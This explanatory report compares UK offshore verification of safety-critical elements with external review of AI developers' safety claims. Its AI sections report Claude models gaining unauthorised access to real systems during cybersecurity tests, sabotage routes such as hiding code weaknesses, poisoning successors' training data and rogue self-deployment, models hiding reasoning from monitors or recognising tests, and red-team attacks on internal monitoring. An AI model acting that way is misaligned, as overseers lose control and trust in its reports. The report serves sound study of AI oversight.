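# Offshore verification of safety-critical elements as a model for independent audits of AI safety claims

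## How does independent verification work on offshore installations?

The law requires independent verification of oil and gas installations in UK waters. The company in charge, legally called the duty holder, is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a non-production installation such as a drilling rig. It must list the installation's safety-critical elements, which are the equipment on which protection from fires, explosions and other major accidents depends. They range from firewater pumps and gas detectors to the software that shuts the plant down. The duty holder must also set out what each element has to do and appoint an outside specialist, the verifier, to check from the design stage onwards that every element suits its purpose and stays in good condition.

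AI developers also rely on safeguards and make claims about them, and offshore verification is one possible model for checking those claims from outside. Whether it would suit them depends on details such as how much the firm decides for itself and how little the verifier can force it to do. Many of these details trace back to an accident in 1988.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On the evening of 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental, started a series of fires that destroyed it. The disaster killed 167 men. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen had little physical evidence. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, the inquiry concluded that the most likely cause was a leak of as little as 30 kg of condensate, mainly propane, over thirty seconds from a spot where maintenance workers had removed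 a pressure relief valve and left a loose cover plate.

The pipelines held far more fuel. Three gas lines to other platforms contained nearly 2,000 tonnes in total, by the figures in *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990). Each line had an emergency shutdown valve on the platform, close to the hatch through which crews handled pipe-cleaning devices. A valve there could keep gas from reaching a break further inboard, but could not stop gas escaping from a break between the valve and the sea. Other equipment also failed to protect the crew. The Labour MP Frank Dobson pointed out in the Commons that the automatic fire pumps had been on manual control and that life rafts would not inflate (Hansard, 1990).

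The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, presented Cullen's report in November 1990 and accepted its conclusions. Cullen found that Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that safety was under control. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions, but the inspection system put too little weight on auditing how the company managed safety. His main recommendation, of 106, was that the operator write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the installation is safe enough to operate. A new installation may not start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Cullen also recommended that new rules mostly set goals and let operators choose how to meet them, and that a single regulator inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety body, take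 over from the Department of Energy. Ministers made the first safety case regulations in November 1992, which HSE says took effect from 31 May 1993.

### From certifying authorities to verifiers

Before the explosion, Piper Alpha already had an outside checker, Lloyd's Register of Shipping. It was one of six certifying authorities that the government approved under rules from 1974. Five were ship classification societies (bodies that survey ships and rate their condition) and the sixth was a group of consultants. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1988), given less than three weeks after the explosion, describes their work. They examined drawings and specifications, assessed the design independently and surveyed the installation. If satisfied, they issued a certificate of fitness, valid for up to five years with annual surveys. The government relied heavily on these bodies. In 1990 Wakeham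 counted 60 inspectors of his own and the equivalent of 450 people working full time for the certifying authorities.

Cullen recommended that certification run alongside safety cases for a time, after which the regulator should decide its future. Potter and Holroyd, two HSE specialists, report in *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (2017) that the regulator chose a check based on each installation's particular hazards, with verifiers appointed by the duty holder. In 1996, a *Modification of the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* put this into law and introduced the "verification scheme", a written plan of what the verifier examines, how and how often.

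Duty holders chose and paid their checkers both before and after 1996. The change that year moved responsibility for the checker's competence from the regulator, which had vetted and audited the six certifying authorities, to the duty holder. In 2017, four former certifying authorities still did most of the verification of operating installations. But a certifying authority that judged an installation unfit could refuse the certificate and had to tell the minister as well as the owner, whereas a verifier issues no certificate and reports to the duty holder.

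The 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico prompted wider adoption of independent verification. Article 17 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/30/EU* (2013) obliged member states to make operators and owners set up independent verification, respond to the verifier's advice, and keep that advice and the record of their response available to the authorities. Britain implemented the directive through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which remain in force with amendments and now also cover offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production. The regulations extended the scheme to environmental harm, so the statutory term since 2015 has been "safety and environmental-critical element", though the older term "safety-critical element" is still in ordinary use.

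### From a hazard to a list of elements

The duty holder first identifies the major accidents that could happen on the installation. Under the 2015 regulations, a major accident is any fire, explosion, loss of well control, release of a dangerous substance, major structural damage or loss of stability that causes death or serious injury or has a significant potential to do so. The term also covers certain diving failures, any other work event that kills or seriously injures five or more people, and serious environmental damage that results from most of these events.

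*Risk-based verification of large offshore systems* (Wang, Matellini and colleagues, 2012) describes one way to identify major accident hazards. A small group from several disciplines lists what could go wrong, then rates the severity and likelihood of each possible consequence as if no protective barriers existed. Severity runs from 0 (no injury or damage) to 5 (several deaths, or loss of the installation), and likelihood runs from A (never known in the industry) to F (every month). Each hazard takes the rating of its worst consequence, and any hazard rated medium or high counts as a major accident hazard.

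A platform may receive gas through a pipeline from a neighbouring field. The last section of the pipeline, the riser, runs from the seabed to the deck. If pipework at the top breaks and the gas ignites, the entire contents of the pipeline can feed the fire. The severity is 5, and Piper Alpha rules out a likelihood grade of A.

The duty holder then makes a written record of the safety-critical elements. The legal definition covers any part of the installation or its plant, including computer programs, whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident. It also covers any part meant wholly or partly to prevent such an accident or limit its effects. A lifting crane is listed under the first criterion because a dropped load can start an accident, and an evacuation system is listed under the second. Procedures and management systems are not listed, as Wang and colleagues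 note, even when much depends on them.

The valve that can cut the riser off from the deck belongs on the list under the second limb, and the law also requires it by name. Goff explains in *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves* (2016) that every riser with an internal diameter of 40 mm or more on a major accident hazard pipeline must have one, placed as far down as is reasonably practicable while still within reach of inspectors and maintenance crews. This rule addresses the weakness in where Piper Alpha's valves were placed. The duty holder still has to decide which parts the element includes. A valve body is useless without the actuator that moves it and the solenoid that triggers the actuator. Goff found repeated failures in both, so listing only the "valve" would leave out parts that can disable it.

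### Performance standards and the duty holder's own tests

A checker can do little with a list of equipment unless it states what each item must achieve. Under Schedule 5 to the 2015 regulations, an operator notifying the regulator of a new design must include a first list of elements "and their required performance". The industry records that performance in a document for each element, called a performance standard. The usual format has five headings, which Richardson and Bowker define in *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide*, a paper on their experience as consultants at the engineering firm Atkins. For the riser valve, the entries might read as follows.

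| Heading | What it covers | Possible entry for the riser valve |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The job the element has to do | Closes fully within 60 seconds of the signal; leaks no more than the platform can safely handle |
| Availability | The share of time it stands ready | Ready whenever the pipeline holds gas |
| Reliability | How likely it is to work on demand | Fails on no more than 1 demand in 100 |
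| Survivability | How it performs once an accident has begun | Still closes after a fire has cut its control lines |
| Interaction | The other elements it depends on | Gas and fire detectors; the shutdown system that sends the signal |

The 60 seconds is the most common of the many closing times that Goff found in use on the UK continental shelf; the other entries are illustrations. No regulation prescribes any of them. On leakage, HSE's *Riser emergency shut down valve (ESDV) leakage assessment* tells inspectors that the law sets no fixed maximum and that the limit depends on how well the installation could control the hazard from the leaking gas. The duty holder therefore writes the standard that the verifier will later hold it to. This is useful where installations differ, but it also lets the duty holder set a standard that is too easy to meet.

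Wang and colleagues advise that a performance standard should usually leave out very small failure probabilities, such as one in a million a year, and instead specify a test or inspection that would support the expectation of such rare failures. Nobody could confirm such a probability by watching one valve, but an inspector can time whether the valve shuts in 60 seconds.

A standard for a working platform also differs from one for the design stage, because it covers how the crew know that the valve still meets the specification set at the design stage after years of salt and wear. Richardson and Bowker found installations that had kept using their design standards unchanged during operation, in at least one case for several years.

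Offshore, assurance means the duty holder's own work of confirming that its elements are and remain suitable. The *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018*, from the industry body Step Change in Safety, distinguishes this from verification, which is the verifier's check on that work. For the valve, assurance means that technicians send the shutdown signal, time the closure, measure the leak and record both figures. Goff urges duty holders to keep the measurements, because recording only a "pass" hides any trend. A valve that took 41 seconds to close two years ago, 48 last year and 55 this year has passed every time, but it needs attention before the next test.

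### What the verifier adds

The duty holder must invite a verifier to comment on the record of safety-critical elements. It must also either have the verifier draw up the verification scheme or consult the verifier while drawing it up. For a production platform, both steps come before the design is complete, when a change still costs little.

If the verifier objects to the contents of the list or the scheme, the duty holder must make a note of the objection, which is called a reservation. Suppose the verifier objects that the list names the riser valve but omits the detectors that trigger it. The duty holder may disagree and leave the list as it is, but it must keep the note. When it submits its safety case, it must also attach a statement, made after considering the verifier's reports and reservations, that the record of elements and their maintenance scheme are or will be suitable. Someone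 at the company must therefore vouch for the list despite the objection. Potter and Holroyd add that a letter of reservation could amount to a significant change to the case for safety, and such a change sends the safety case back to the regulator.

A verifier must pass a two-part test of independence. They must not consider any aspect of an item for which they bear or have borne responsibility, or where something might compromise their objectivity. They must also be separate enough from any management system with past or present responsibility for the item to stay objective. Under the 1996 wording, earlier responsibility ruled a person out only if it might compromise their objectivity. Since 2015 it has ruled them out by itself, so an engineer who helped to specify the riser valve cannot verify it, however fair-minded they are. The test does not mention fees. Competence is a separate condition,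 and a firm acting as verifier needs enough suitably qualified, experienced and independent staff.

The scheme must cover the matters listed in Schedule 4, including the principles for selecting the verifier, the flow of information to them, the nature and frequency of examination and testing, the records of findings and remedies, how findings reach a suitable level of the duty holder's management, and the arrangements for review. Within those limits, the verifier can devote more effort to elements that carry more risk. Wang and colleagues rank each element by its role in controlling a hazard and by how serious the consequences of its failure would be, so that the verifier spends more time on a riser valve than on a minor alarm.

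A verifier examines the equipment, watches the duty holder's tests, reads its records, or combines these methods. For a temporary refuge, the shelter in which a crew waits out a fire, Wang and colleagues suggest yearly visual examinations and a review of all the maintenance records over two years, about half in each. A scheme for the riser valve might have the verifier witness one closure a year, read the records of all the others, and examine the actuator. HSE's *Failure of pipeline emergency shut-down valve* (2010) warned the industry about an actuator whose spring mechanism, meant to shut the valve, had failed and left it stuck open. HSE asked for immediate inspection of the spring housings on other such valves.

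Suppose the verifier goes offshore and the valve takes 74 seconds to close. The technicians work it back and forth a few times, and on the fourth attempt it closes in 57 seconds. The valve has still failed the test, because in a fire it would have to work on the first attempt. Inspectors found this practice in 2006 and 2007. HSE's *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves* lists valves that failed at first, were retested until they met the standard, and then returned to normal service without any review.

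The verifier reports what they examined and tested, what they found and what remedy they recommend. They must also tell the duty holder where it has departed from the scheme, for example by letting tests slip. The duty holder must take appropriate action and record it. For the slow valve, that would mean finding out why it stuck, because lubrication alone leaves the cause in place. Nearly half of the failed valves in Goff's survey had failed before. The duty holder must also report the failure to HSE under separate accident-reporting rules and decide whether gas can keep flowing in the meantime. If an activity significantly raises the risk of a major accident, the duty holder must by law reduce the risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, suspending the activity if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours.

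Finally, the duty holder must review the scheme as often as appropriate and refer any material change in the safety case to the verifier for comment. For example, if the platform later took gas from a second field through the same riser, the old leak limit and closing time might no longer be good enough. The scheme stays in effect for as long as the installation exists.

### Why the interval between tests matters

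A shutdown valve stays open and idle nearly all the time. If corrosion seizes it, nobody notices until someone tries to close it. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* states that the chance that a hidden failure has occurred keeps growing until a test reveals the failure and someone repairs it.

The arithmetic is simple. Let λ be the number of dangerous hidden failures per year and T the time between tests in years. Straight after a good test, the chance that the valve has failed is zero. After a time t it is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt, so it climbs in a straight line and reaches λT just before the next test. An emergency may come at any point on that line, and the average height of the line is half its final height:

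average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

If a valve fails 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years, yearly tests give an average probability of failure on demand of 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1%. Testing the same valve monthly gives 0.02 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.08%. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives this formula for cases where repairs are quick compared with the test interval and real demands are rare, at most one a year and at most twice as frequent as the tests. The formula also assumes that the test finds every dangerous fault, but a test that moves the valve only part of the way may miss some.

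The figure of 0.02 is close to the rate seen in practice. Goff estimated about 5,500 tests on UK riser valves over seven years, an average of two per valve per year, with 68 failures. That is a failure rate of 1.2% per test, compared with an industry standard of 1%. For the 396 valves then on record, it works out to about 0.025 failures per valve per year. With two tests a year, the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.6%. The true numbers are probably higher, because reporting was patchy in the early years, not every company answered the survey, and about a third of all failures were discovered during real demands rather than tests.

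Some of the valves in the survey had gone three, four, seven or eight years without a test, well beyond the intervals their duty holders had set. At 0.02 failures a year, a valve left untested for eight years has an average probability of failure of nearly 8% over that period, and by the end the chance that it will not close is about 15%. A verifier can therefore discover that a risk figure in the safety case is no longer true just by comparing test dates with the schedule.

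### Who answers for safety

The duty holder appoints and pays the verifier, which gives the verifier a commercial reason to keep the duty holder content. But the law also requires the duty holder to give the verifier suitable authority to do the job, arrange for information to pass between them, and ensure that the verifier's staff are qualified for their tasks.

Under Article 17 of the directive, the operator or owner remains responsible for the correct and safe functioning of the equipment, whatever the verifier finds. The UK regulations likewise put the duties on the duty holder. They allow one defence for a company prosecuted over its verification scheme, and an approving report from a verifier would not be enough to establish it. The company must prove that the offence was due to somebody other than an employee, and that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence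 itself.

The regulator for oil and gas is HSE, acting jointly with the responsible government minister. It decides whether to accept the safety case, which an operator must send at least six months before a production platform starts up, and it inspects whether the whole chain of checks is connected, but it does not test the riser valve itself. Inspectors look for what Potter and Holroyd call a "line of sight" from the event that could start an accident, through the element meant to stop it and that element's performance standard, to the duty holder's tests and the verifier's examination. In a pilot project, a team of HSE specialists read an installation's safety case, scheme and verifier's reports, picked two or three severe and unusual hazards, and followed each one down the chain. Potter and Holroyd cite the rig *Interocean 2* as a warning. Its stability assessment assumed generic damage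 from a ship collision, but the rig sank under tow when shifting cargo sheared off deck vents and opened a very large space to the sea. A verifier could have confirmed every item on a list built from that assessment and still missed the hazard that sank the rig. HSE has also had broader doubts about how well verification works in practice.

The regulator can check the verification records. The duty holder must keep the scheme, the reservations, the verifier's reports and the notes of action at an address it has given the regulator, and it must keep the test records until six months after the operations in question have ended. At least every five years, it must review the safety case thoroughly and send the regulator a summary of the results. The regulator can order revisions to the safety case at any time. If it does not accept the revisions, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation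 may not operate until the suspension ends. It can also prohibit operation if it considers the measures against a major accident insufficient, whereas the verifier can neither suspend the safety case nor prohibit operation.

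## What do AI developers claim about their safeguards, and who checks?

An offshore verifier starts from the duty holder's written list of safety-critical elements and the written performance standard for each. The nearest AI equivalents are the documents in which developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models and systems, describe their safeguards. A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter that blocks help with weapons, account monitoring, or protection against model theft.

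### Where the claims appear

Developers make their safety claims in four main kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will look for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI calls its own a preparedness framework. A system card describes how the developer tested a particular model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks, and includes staff survey results and a section on external testing. In a risk report, the developer argues that the danger from one or more models is at a stated level. A safeguard report describes one set of protections and the evidence that they work.

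Some of these claims are precise enough for anyone with the underlying data to check. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on a staff survey in which "0 of 16 participants" believed that, within three months and with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, compared the figure with Anthropic's own system card. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Three had thought such a replacement likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic went back to them. METR judged that the wording somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five.

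Other claims are much harder to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that catastrophic harm from "unknown pervasive misalignment" is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Such misalignment would mean that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, in nearly all situations, without anyone having noticed. An outsider can examine the argument for this claim, but its wording specifies no measurement that would show it to be false.

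The same report also covered a specific safeguard, Anthropic's classifiers, which are automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, but they did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the omission. A checker with access to the logs could establish whether a filter is running on a given stream of conversations and compare that with what the company said would happen. An offshore verifier finds an overdue valve test in the same way.

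### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

AI developers make their broadest promises in their safety frameworks, which some laws now refer to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion, the researchers gave a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

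Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that at least one competitor already uses.

The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median was 20%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Risk officers and internal auditors both work for the company, so a firm with both would still lack anything like an offshore verifier.

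The researchers also found that the wording gave companies wide discretion. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Under the criteria, companies should set thresholds in pairs, so that if a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must reach another. That second measure would serve the same purpose as an offshore performance standard. Without it, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a company has kept its commitment.

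These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they involve subjective judgement. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the scorers. Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The frameworks have also changed since they were scored. Anthropic listed several changes to its framework in the August 2026 risk report, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

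### Testing a system and verifying a claim

An outsider can test a model directly or check whether a developer's statement is true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify developers' claims and also to evaluate systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They report that most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. By "assurance" they mean the confidence an audit gives outsiders, whereas offshore the word refers to the operator's own testing.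 At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system.

Vague claims are probably one reason outside testers tend to test models rather than check developers' commitments. A tester can always give a model a task and record the result, but cannot check whether a developer has kept a promise to act "as appropriate", because the promise sets no specific standard.

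Much of the testing takes place around the release of a model, sometimes over a short period. METR had limited time in March 2026 to test an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that the model could complete tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, succeeding half the time. The margin of error ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* describes the model as at the limit of what METR's methods can measure. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.

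Governments also test models by agreement with their developers, through bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency, and the UK AI Security Institute. During one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute published its own report of the incident on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was deliberately running without its cyber safeguards. Such a test measures what a system might do without safeguards, but not whether the safeguards work, just as a study of how gas burns does not test whether a shutdown valve will close.

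Attacking a safeguard is closer to what an offshore verifier does. METR's *Updates*, a running list of its publications, includes two such exercises from 2026. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the monitoring and security around the AI agents that Anthropic uses internally. In the second, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

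### METR's first review of a sabotage report

METR has also checked developers' written arguments, and it described its check of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) in unusual detail. The October 2025 report argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It considered nine routes, including a model hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of its successors, or running copies of itself without permission. Three general claims about Claude Opus 4 supported the conclusion: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

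METR received a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025 and finished its review on 28 October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic supplied: the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and written and spoken answers to questions. METR also sent an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny. "Assurance" again has a wider meaning here than it does offshore, since an outsider was asking the company to vouch for facts.

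One of those assumptions concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intent. If training has penalised a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them, which would make the monitors less useful. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An offshore verifier does much the same as METR when asking for the measured closing time behind a technician's "pass".

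Anthropic discovered a second error in a similar way the following year. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts to share with METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. In both cases the company found its own mistake only because an outsider had asked to see the material.

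METR could confirm much less by itself. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, since this might reveal any misstatements. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but by the time of the review METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. It also relied on evidence from Anthropic for the accuracy of the monitors. It considered running its own test but decided against it because its examples of bad behaviour did not match what the monitors were meant to detect.

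METR agreed with the main conclusion. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and seventeen minor issues. Three significant and nine minor issues remained after both sides made revisions. One of the remaining significant issues was that the model might have learned to recognise a test without writing that down. If so, its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed.

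### Later reviews and their terms

The second review, of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, took about three weeks from 11 February 2026. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It also said it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It asked Anthropic for falsifiable claims about the abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

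The exchange also produced figures on Anthropic's own checks. An automatic scan of training tasks, meant to find any that rewarded a model for seeking power, had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff did a basic check of whether the unscanned tasks looked more worrying than the rest, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. Monitoring of the coding tool Claude Code had 10% coverage, which METR recommended raising to nearly 100%. A performance standard could use figures like these, because a later checker can measure them again.

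Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In May 2026, METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it, which a reader who saw only the verdict would not have known. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report to go on. Its agreement rested partly on its own evaluations and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

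For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relations with the companies had affected the design of the exercise.

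The terms of these reviews have varied widely.

| Assessment | What the evaluators received | What a company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to questions, one staff interview | Review the text under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers on more than two dozen points | Veto or redact |
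| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Internal models with their raw reasoning; non-public information on use and monitoring | Redact non-public information or withdraw silently, but not veto the public report |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | Veto or redact |
| Research automation section of the same report, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information, though the evaluators could disclose that it had done so |

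In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work on the October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic did not use its right to redact. A trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors also has the authority to request an external review of the risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) pointed out that the trust had not done so when the report came out.

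In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, was also working as an evaluator. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members, who can publish their conclusions without a company veto.

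The wider access came with a different limit, on what METR could publish. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions.

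## Who proposes naming critical safeguards and having them verified?

METR's reviews of Anthropic began with whatever argument the company had written, and there was no agreed list of safeguards with a standard for each. Several proposals published since 2024 would supply parts of such a list. Offshore law is a convenient yardstick for them because it requires the duty holder to do all four of these things: name its critical elements, set a standard for each, have an outsider check them against that standard, and keep the checks going for as long as the installation exists.

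### Listing the safeguards against misuse

The nearest AI equivalent to an offshore list comes from *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The document covers misuse safeguards, which are technical measures that stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model, and recommends five steps to developers.

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, which it can do by rewording promises it has already made. If a usage policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, for example, the matching requirement would be that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The requirement puts the duty on the company rather than the customer, and gives a tester a claim to try to disprove. The institute also wants developers to state whom they expect the safeguards to stop and what they are assuming, because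 a filter that stops a casual attacker may not stop a well-funded team.

In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards, which the institute sorts into three groups. System safeguards, such as a filter on the model's answers, stop someone who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards, such as closing accounts, keep people who would misuse the model from using it. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two groups working over time. The institute's list could be broader than offshore lists, which leave out procedures and management systems, but it is narrower in that it does not cover security against model theft.

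The developer then collects evidence that the safeguards work. It might hire people to attack them (red-teaming) or test them on a fixed set of harmful requests. The institute considers it important that third parties either gather this evidence or assess the developer's. Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's restrictions. Finally, the developer explains in writing why the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute sees value in having outsiders critique this justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

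The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template of questions for developers to answer. All of this is advice, and a developer could follow it without writing down a number. "Safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks" is clearer than most company commitments, but no safeguard prevents every attack, so a verifier would still need to know how much failure is acceptable.

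The institute followed up with a worked example, which it introduced in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues imagine a developer whose red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer enters that estimate into a model of how much such obstacles would discourage misuse, and gets an updated estimate of risk while the system is in use. If a new jailbreak cut the effort from 200 hours to 20, for example, the estimated risk would rise and the developer would know to act. Hours of effort are harder to measure than a valve's closing time because they depend on the attackers' skill, but a later tester could repeat the measurement.

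### Setting a level that safeguards must reach

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a more quantitative approach in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer would first set a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed, expressed if possible as a probability and a severity over a period of time. It would then choose key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, as proxies for the danger, and key control indicators as proxies for how well the safeguards work. The thresholds for the two are paired, so that if a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the corresponding control indicator must reach its own.

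The paper's example, which is labeled fictional, uses Cybench, a test of hacking skill. If a model scores 60%, the developer must maintain a specified level of security against theft. This is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Once a developer has fixed any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold, the third follows. A simplified calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why. Let p be the yearly chance of a given catastrophe if there were no safeguards, s the share of serious attempts that the safeguards stop, and r the highest yearly chance the developer will tolerate. Then

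p × (1 − s) ≤ r, so s ≥ 1 − r / p

Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. A model that would bring a 5% chance without safeguards needs safeguards that stop at least 80% of serious attempts. If its successor would bring a 20% chance, the safeguards must stop at least 95%. If the developer can stop only 90%, Campos and colleagues would have it pause development until it can stop 95%. They expect that in practice developers will have to limit capability, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks.

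They describe three kinds of control indicator. The first covers containment, mainly security against theft, and they would count these indicators as valid only after outsiders had audited them. The second covers deployment, and an example might be the number of jailbroken interactions per month. The third covers what they call assurance processes, which are ways of showing that a model is safe even though it has dangerous abilities. This use of "assurance" is broader than the offshore one. They noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

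A control indicator summarizes the combined effect of several safeguards in a single number, while an offshore performance standard applies to a single element. The combined number is closer to what the public cares about, which is whether the safeguards prevent the harm. But if it drops from 95% to 85%, a verifier cannot tell from the number alone which safeguard has deteriorated, and needs to know that to recommend a repair.

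The proposal also differs on who decides how much risk is acceptable. An offshore duty holder writes its own performance standards, but Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance for AI, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The FAA allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flying). Until a regulator sets a tolerance for AI, they want developers to set and publish their own.

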